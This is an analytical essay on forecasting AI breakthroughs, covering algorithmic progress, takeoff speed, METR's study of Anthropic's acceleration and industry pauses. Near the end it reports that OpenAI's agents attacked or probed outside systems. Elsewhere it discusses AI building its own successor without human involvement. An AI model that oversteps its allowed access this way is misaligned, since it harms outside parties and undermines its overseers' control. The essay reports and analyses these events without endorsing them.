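Google researchers designed the transformer for translation. Turning it into ChatGPT required much larger models, far more text and a way of training models to follow instructions. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows a model worked examples with the steps written out. Anyone with access to a large model could use the technique immediately, but training a model to reason this way at length by itself took longer.

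The starting date for RL is the most debatable. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, which had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. STaR is a simple relative of the method DeepSeek later used to train R1. One could just as well date the start to AlphaGo in 2016 or to the RL research of the 1980s.

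Nobody could have made this table in advance, because in 2017 the transformer was one promising design among many. The delay in premise (d) begins when researchers have the missing piece, but they may not recognize it for years. If the idea that capable agents need is already in some little-read paper, premise (c) is true today and the delay has started.

Once a method has visibly worked, others follow much faster. For example, DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. Making good agents took longer. Karpathy said coding agents basically started working in December 2025, 15 months after o1-preview.

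### How much progress came from a few ideas

If progress has come from thousands of small improvements, one more idea is unlikely to change much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether it has in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that better methods had reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

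In one experiment, researchers removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computation needed by less than half. Together, the improvements and the transformer itself made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, because the gains overlapped.

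That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend held up to the largest training runs of 2017, the transformer's advantage at that scale would be about 77-fold.

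For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total gain of 3,360 times. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 352 of this, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text for another 3.7. The gains multiply, so the researchers compare their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

So two ideas may account for nearly nine-tenths of the measured progress. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. DeepSeek's R1 is more than 20,000 times larger. The researchers also left out improvements in training data because the estimates were too uncertain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, though it relies on its author's experience in the field instead of detailed evidence.

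The study also covers only pretraining. A commenter on Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that later training stages should be included, because training on checkable answers let models do mathematics and programming that GPT-4 could not. Including those stages would probably add one more large idea to the list.

Both sides can cite this result. People who expect a breakthrough can say that a single design mattered more than everything else combined. But the design's effect was gradual, because its advantage over LSTMs grew with computing budgets, which increased about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the steady progress people attribute to new ideas may come from old ideas becoming more effective at larger scale.

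Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this finding as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much more progress is possible. If someone discovered an equally scale-dependent method now, a large developer could try it with today's computing power. Gains as large as those the transformer delivered over several years might then arrive in one or two training runs.

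### Byrnes's case for a fast transition

Byrnes expects a much more abrupt jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that once a system built on the brain's learning algorithm does anything impressive, researchers will need about 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superhuman. He thinks this would take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run took the system from unimpressive to superhuman. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

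Byrnes expects a sudden jump mainly because a system that learned everything for itself would look useless until it understood language and could do intellectual work that language models can't. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but it then needs a lot of work to surpass them. With the self-taught system, most of the difficulty would come before anyone outside the field noticed it. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass it.

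He also expects hardware to be no obstacle. He guesses that training such a system to adult human level would take a couple of weeks with roughly the computing power of one gaming graphics card. Enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies. Engineers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcase wheels are a weak precedent for AI because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them.

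### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that even if intelligence has a simple core, turning it into working algorithms could still take a long time. The transformer is a fair example. Programmers can write its central operation in a few lines, but ChatGPT came more than five years after the transformer was introduced. Byrnes could answer that most of those years went into scaling up imitation, which the system he envisions wouldn't need.

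Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects gradual change, argues that developers would use speed, size and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so useful but flawed versions should appear first. Byrnes responds that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one that would let a system become impressive but hold it just below superhuman ability.

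The time needed to gain experience could prevent a sudden jump. If an adult's learning takes twenty years, fitting it into two weeks means learning about 520 times faster. A chess program can do that because it plays against itself, but an agent learning to settle insurance claims has to wait for customers' replies and surveyors' reports. It could learn from many customers at once, but only if someone let thousands of inexperienced copies handle real claims. Byrnes might reply that a system with human-like learning would pick up the general skills from books and simulations and need only a few weeks in any particular office. Even then, each job would take a few weeks to learn after the breakthrough, plus whatever time employers took to trust the system.

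The AlphaZero comparison has a similar weakness. In Go, AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, an exact result and an opponent that improved as fast as it did. StarCraft II also has a simulator and a clear winner, but DeepMind's program failed at it when trained from scratch. AlphaZero's quick rise past human level may therefore be due as much to Go as to the kind of algorithm.

Byrnes bases his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years on his view of the brain, not on measurement, so anyone who doubts that view has no reason to accept the estimate. The opposite estimate in *AI 2027* is for improving a different kind of system, so it doesn't refute his. If he is right about the algorithm, a short transition is plausible, and the usual evidence for continuity would give little warning of it.

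### Whether more chips would shorten the delay

In the five and a half years between the transformer and ChatGPT, the computing budgets of leading models grew roughly 2,000-fold at the usual rate. Developers therefore spent a good part of that time waiting for bigger machines, which they now have, and for investors willing to pay for them.

If a new method could be added to existing models, developers should be able to use it years sooner than if they had to start from scratch. DeepSeek could release R1 so soon after o1-preview because it already had a strong base model and the chips to train it further, although seeing OpenAI succeed must also have helped. A solution to continual learning might spread in the same way, and every large developer might retrain its best model within months.

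More computing power also leaves room for error in estimates like Byrnes's. If his system needed a thousand graphics cards instead of one, many companies could still afford it the same week.

A method that required starting again would benefit less. Its first versions would have to compete with language models on which companies have spent many billions of dollars, and would probably look worse. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's lead was much narrower in small models, so a laboratory that could afford only small tests might have underestimated the transformer. Large developers can run bigger tests, but each one takes chips away from products that already earn money.

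More chips also don't shorten the parts of the delay that depend on other people. After a breakthrough in learning on the job, developers would still have to find out which lessons an agent remembers wrongly, connect it to employers' software and test it on cases that take months to settle. With reasoning models, 15 months of such work was enough to produce useful programming agents, whose work can be tested in minutes. Claims handling would probably take longer, and most other office work is closer to claims handling than to programming.

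## How soon such a breakthrough might come

Premise (c) is that researchers can find the missing method within about five years. A discovery is harder to forecast than a trend, since anyone who could describe the missing method precisely would already have most of it. Discussing reasoning models in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox writes that breakthroughs like this "are hard to anticipate". The simplest approach is to estimate how often such discoveries happen, regardless of what this one might be.

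### A waiting-time model

Suppose major breakthroughs arrive at random, once every five years on average. This rate is only an illustration. If λ is the average number of breakthroughs per year and t is the number of years, then:

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−λt)

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 + λt) × e^(−λt)

Over three years, λt is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which gives the first row of this table. The second row doubles the rate.

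| Average wait | At least one in 3 years | At least two in 3 years | At least one in 5 years | At least two in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 45% | 12% | 63% | 26% |
| 2.5 years | 70% | 34% | 86% | 59% |

Doubling the rate helps most if two pieces are missing, because it nearly triples the chance of finding both within three years.

The rate of such breakthroughs is largely a guess. Someone might count three in 14 years: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. With so few events, the standard 95% interval for the average wait runs from about a year and a half to more than twenty years. Other people would leave out reasoning models or add GPT-3. Starting the count with AlexNet may also overstate the rate.

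The formula also treats breakthroughs as independent, so a long gap doesn't make the next one more likely. In practice, one success can attract money and people to a line of research, as OpenAI's o1 did, and make the next success come sooner. The easiest discoveries may also have been made already, which would make the next one take longer.

Relevance matters more than either of these. AlphaFold was a breakthrough by most standards, but it didn't improve agents that handle insurance claims. If only one breakthrough in three removes a limit on agents, the chance of a useful one within five years falls from 63% to 28%, or from 86% to 49% at the doubled rate. People who think the missing piece is specific therefore have reason to be less confident about (c) than the overall rate of past AI breakthroughs would suggest.

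### What forecasters expect

Almost all published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, rather than when someone will find a new method. The events they cover also differ a lot.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) about AGI. It defined AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with older definitions. Its "weakly general AI" must pass some examinations, pass a conversation test and play a difficult Atari game. Its "first general AI system" must also assemble a model car with a robot, so that question is partly about physical work.

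Other forecasts cover only AI research. METR's *Notes* include Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the model used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028, AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement.

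| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |

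The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition also requires AGI to beat 90% of professionals in every field, which a capable general agent needn't do.

None of these dates is a direct estimate of premise (c). The panellists and the Metaculus forecasters could allow for new methods, but an early date may mean either that a forecaster expects a breakthrough soon or that they think none is needed. It would be better to ask each forecaster how likely capable agents are by 2031, and how likely they are by then if nobody finds a new method. The difference between the two probabilities would show how much the forecaster is counting on a discovery.

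Forecasts based on trends depend more on current methods. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth since 2024 to developers spending more on RL. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, though it estimates a median of three years to AGI at the current rate. But breakthroughs such as the transformer and reasoning models helped produce these trends, so extending them assumes that equally helpful advances will keep coming.

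### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do on the MATH benchmark a year later. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute says that, judging by recent benchmark results, its own median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

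In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. By November 2026, METR was measuring week-long tasks.

Forecasts of real work, by contrast, have overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would by now be completing software tasks that take a person months. Naam calculates that this overestimates the length of tasks agents can reliably do inside AI companies by more than a hundredfold. The difference between newcomers' and experts' working times could explain only part of that gap.

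Sceptics and optimists can each claim to have been right, depending on the measure. The MATH forecast is probably the most instructive for premise (c). The forecasters were wrong partly because chain-of-thought prompting arrived within the year, and it is hard to judge how much to allow for a method nobody has heard of.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The waiting-time model's results depend heavily on whether AI is speeding up the search. The best evidence on this is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and data on staff numbers and spending on agents, and conducted about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the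 report at length.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

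METR then asked what had caused the change. It was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If both the doubling and the 80% are right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI.

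Unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by including newer internal models. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR also acknowledged that its figure might mislead. The news agency AP reports that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that METR's team had some internal disagreements. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can catch up by using ideas that others have already shown to work, but a breakthrough requires a new idea.

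### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors would probably welcome news that its research was accelerating.

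METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other data, and said the public one understated the acceleration.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't judge it.

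### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its researchers said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and for Mythos Preview the average was four times. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

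METR treated the October answers, which came from informal polls on the company's chat system, as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a controlled trial, METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed they were working faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says newer models seem to speed programmers up, but METR can no longer measure the effect reliably with such trials because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

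Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. They produced eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so he didn't conclude that research was eight times faster. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone more than double each researcher's output. But models can write longer code than necessary, in which case the eightfold increase overstates the gain. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

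A twelvefold gain for individuals could even be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If people become s times faster at a share p of the work and no faster at the rest, the overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If half of the research work is done 12 times faster, the overall pace of research rises about 1.8-fold. Even infinitely fast work on that half could only double it. The other half might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which result to believe.

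### Whether spending explains it

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. In Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports similar objections from critics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some critics complained about the study's rigour, and others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Holtz and Krier were speaking for themselves, but both work for Anthropic's competitors.

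METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this, because companies also spend money on staff, data, small experiments and running agents. The money spent on agents counts under both explanations, since it is an input to research and also how AI contributes. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the past than they seem to.

The two explanations should lead to different forecasts, though. If extra spending caused most of the acceleration, the pace will fall back when budgets stop growing so quickly. If better models caused it, each new model should help to build the next one sooner on the same budget. If Anthropic's progress kept accelerating in a year when its budget grew slowly, that would favour METR's explanation.

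### How strong the feedback is

A July 2026 paper described in the Notes is about whether this feedback could be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued in September that it is not strong enough. On his reading of the data, the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple series shows what such a shortfall could mean. Suppose one unit of improvement speeds up research enough to produce r further units, which in turn produce r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

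total improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

A loop that needs to be five times stronger has an r of 0.2, so each unit of improvement eventually becomes 1.25 units. A loop that needs to be ten times stronger has an r of 0.1, so each unit becomes 1.11. At an r of 0.9, each unit would become ten. The series is much simpler than Naam's calculation, but it shows why AI can help with its own development without causing an explosion.

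Naam wrote this two months before METR's study came out. He said that better data were needed and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. The study is some evidence that the loop is stronger than he calculated. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

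### Whether faster engineering brings new ideas

Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of progress would not mean that breakthroughs arrive twice as often. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks, and developers can raise those scores by applying known methods faster. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, automated research could only speed up progress within the present approach, or it could change the nature of AI itself.

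The best reason to expect more ideas is that engineering has been a large part of past breakthroughs. Reasoning models combined known ingredients, yet more than two years passed between the STaR paper and o1-preview. If a similar idea for learning on the job is already in an obscure paper, thousands of agents that reproduce and test such papers could find it much sooner than people would. When experiments take little effort, researchers can also try ideas that seem unlikely to work. AlphaEvolve has already found better algorithms this way for problems where a program can score the result.

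However, this kind of search is not well suited to learning on the job, because testing whether an agent keeps improving for six months may take six months, no matter how quickly researchers wrote its code. They could run shorter trials or simulate an office, but then they might choose a method that works only in the simulation. Testing would also be slow if a new method, like the transformer, showed most of its advantage only in large models.

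Agents also seem to contribute less to ideas than to testing them. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, and Anthropic's staff told METR that they use it mainly as an assistant. OpenAI researchers still credited people with most, though not quite all, of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's study therefore doesn't justify doubling the rate in the waiting-time model, but it probably justifies a smaller increase.

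### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed on these questions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected.

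Erdil said the main difference between them was how likely they thought a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems learn to use them so much more efficiently that they might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10% to 20% chance of this happening in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

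Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected limitations such as data inefficiency to then "melt away relatively quickly". In his forecast, unlike in the single-breakthrough claim, existing methods first produce agents good enough to do AI research, and those agents then find whatever was missing. If he is right, premise (c) will turn out to be true, but capable research agents will not have needed the discovery.

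Kokotajlo's view still depends on today's agents developing better judgment. An agent that can't tell which experiments are worth running might automate most of a laboratory's work but leave people to find the new method. Kokotajlo could reply that judgment is improving under existing methods, and METR's latest results slightly support this.

Patel's view has moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In 2025 he thought models might take another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job, even if a first version of continual learning appeared within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded a few days before the debate came out, he said he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still says models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

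Erdil's shorter-term predictions will be easier to check. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop that sells many thousands of computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would remove some of the best evidence for premise (a), but only if a single system learned unfamiliar games quickly, without long training on each one.

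### Pauses and a slower pace

Developers may also choose to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, urging companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as AP reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

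OpenAI has already stopped some work after its agents attacked or probed outside systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in RL training for models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November, so customers seem to have waited only weeks.

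Under the waiting-time model, a short pause in research would only slightly reduce the chance of a breakthrough. If all research stopped for six months of the next three years, the chance of at least one breakthrough in that period would fall from 45% to 39%, or from 70% to 63% at the doubled rate. A slowdown that halved the doubled rate for all three years would reduce the chance from 70% to 45%.

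Real pauses also don't stop all research. A laboratory that can't train its largest model can still test new methods on small ones, and may have more chips free for it. Restrictions on release delay the use of a breakthrough more than its discovery. Companies that work outside the main approach, such as AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence, might continue unless a law covered them too.

The measure regulators choose could matter as much as how strict they are. thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track and pace progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It would reflect a larger or better-trained base model, but it could miss a method that let a finished model learn on the job, because the base model would predict text no better than before.
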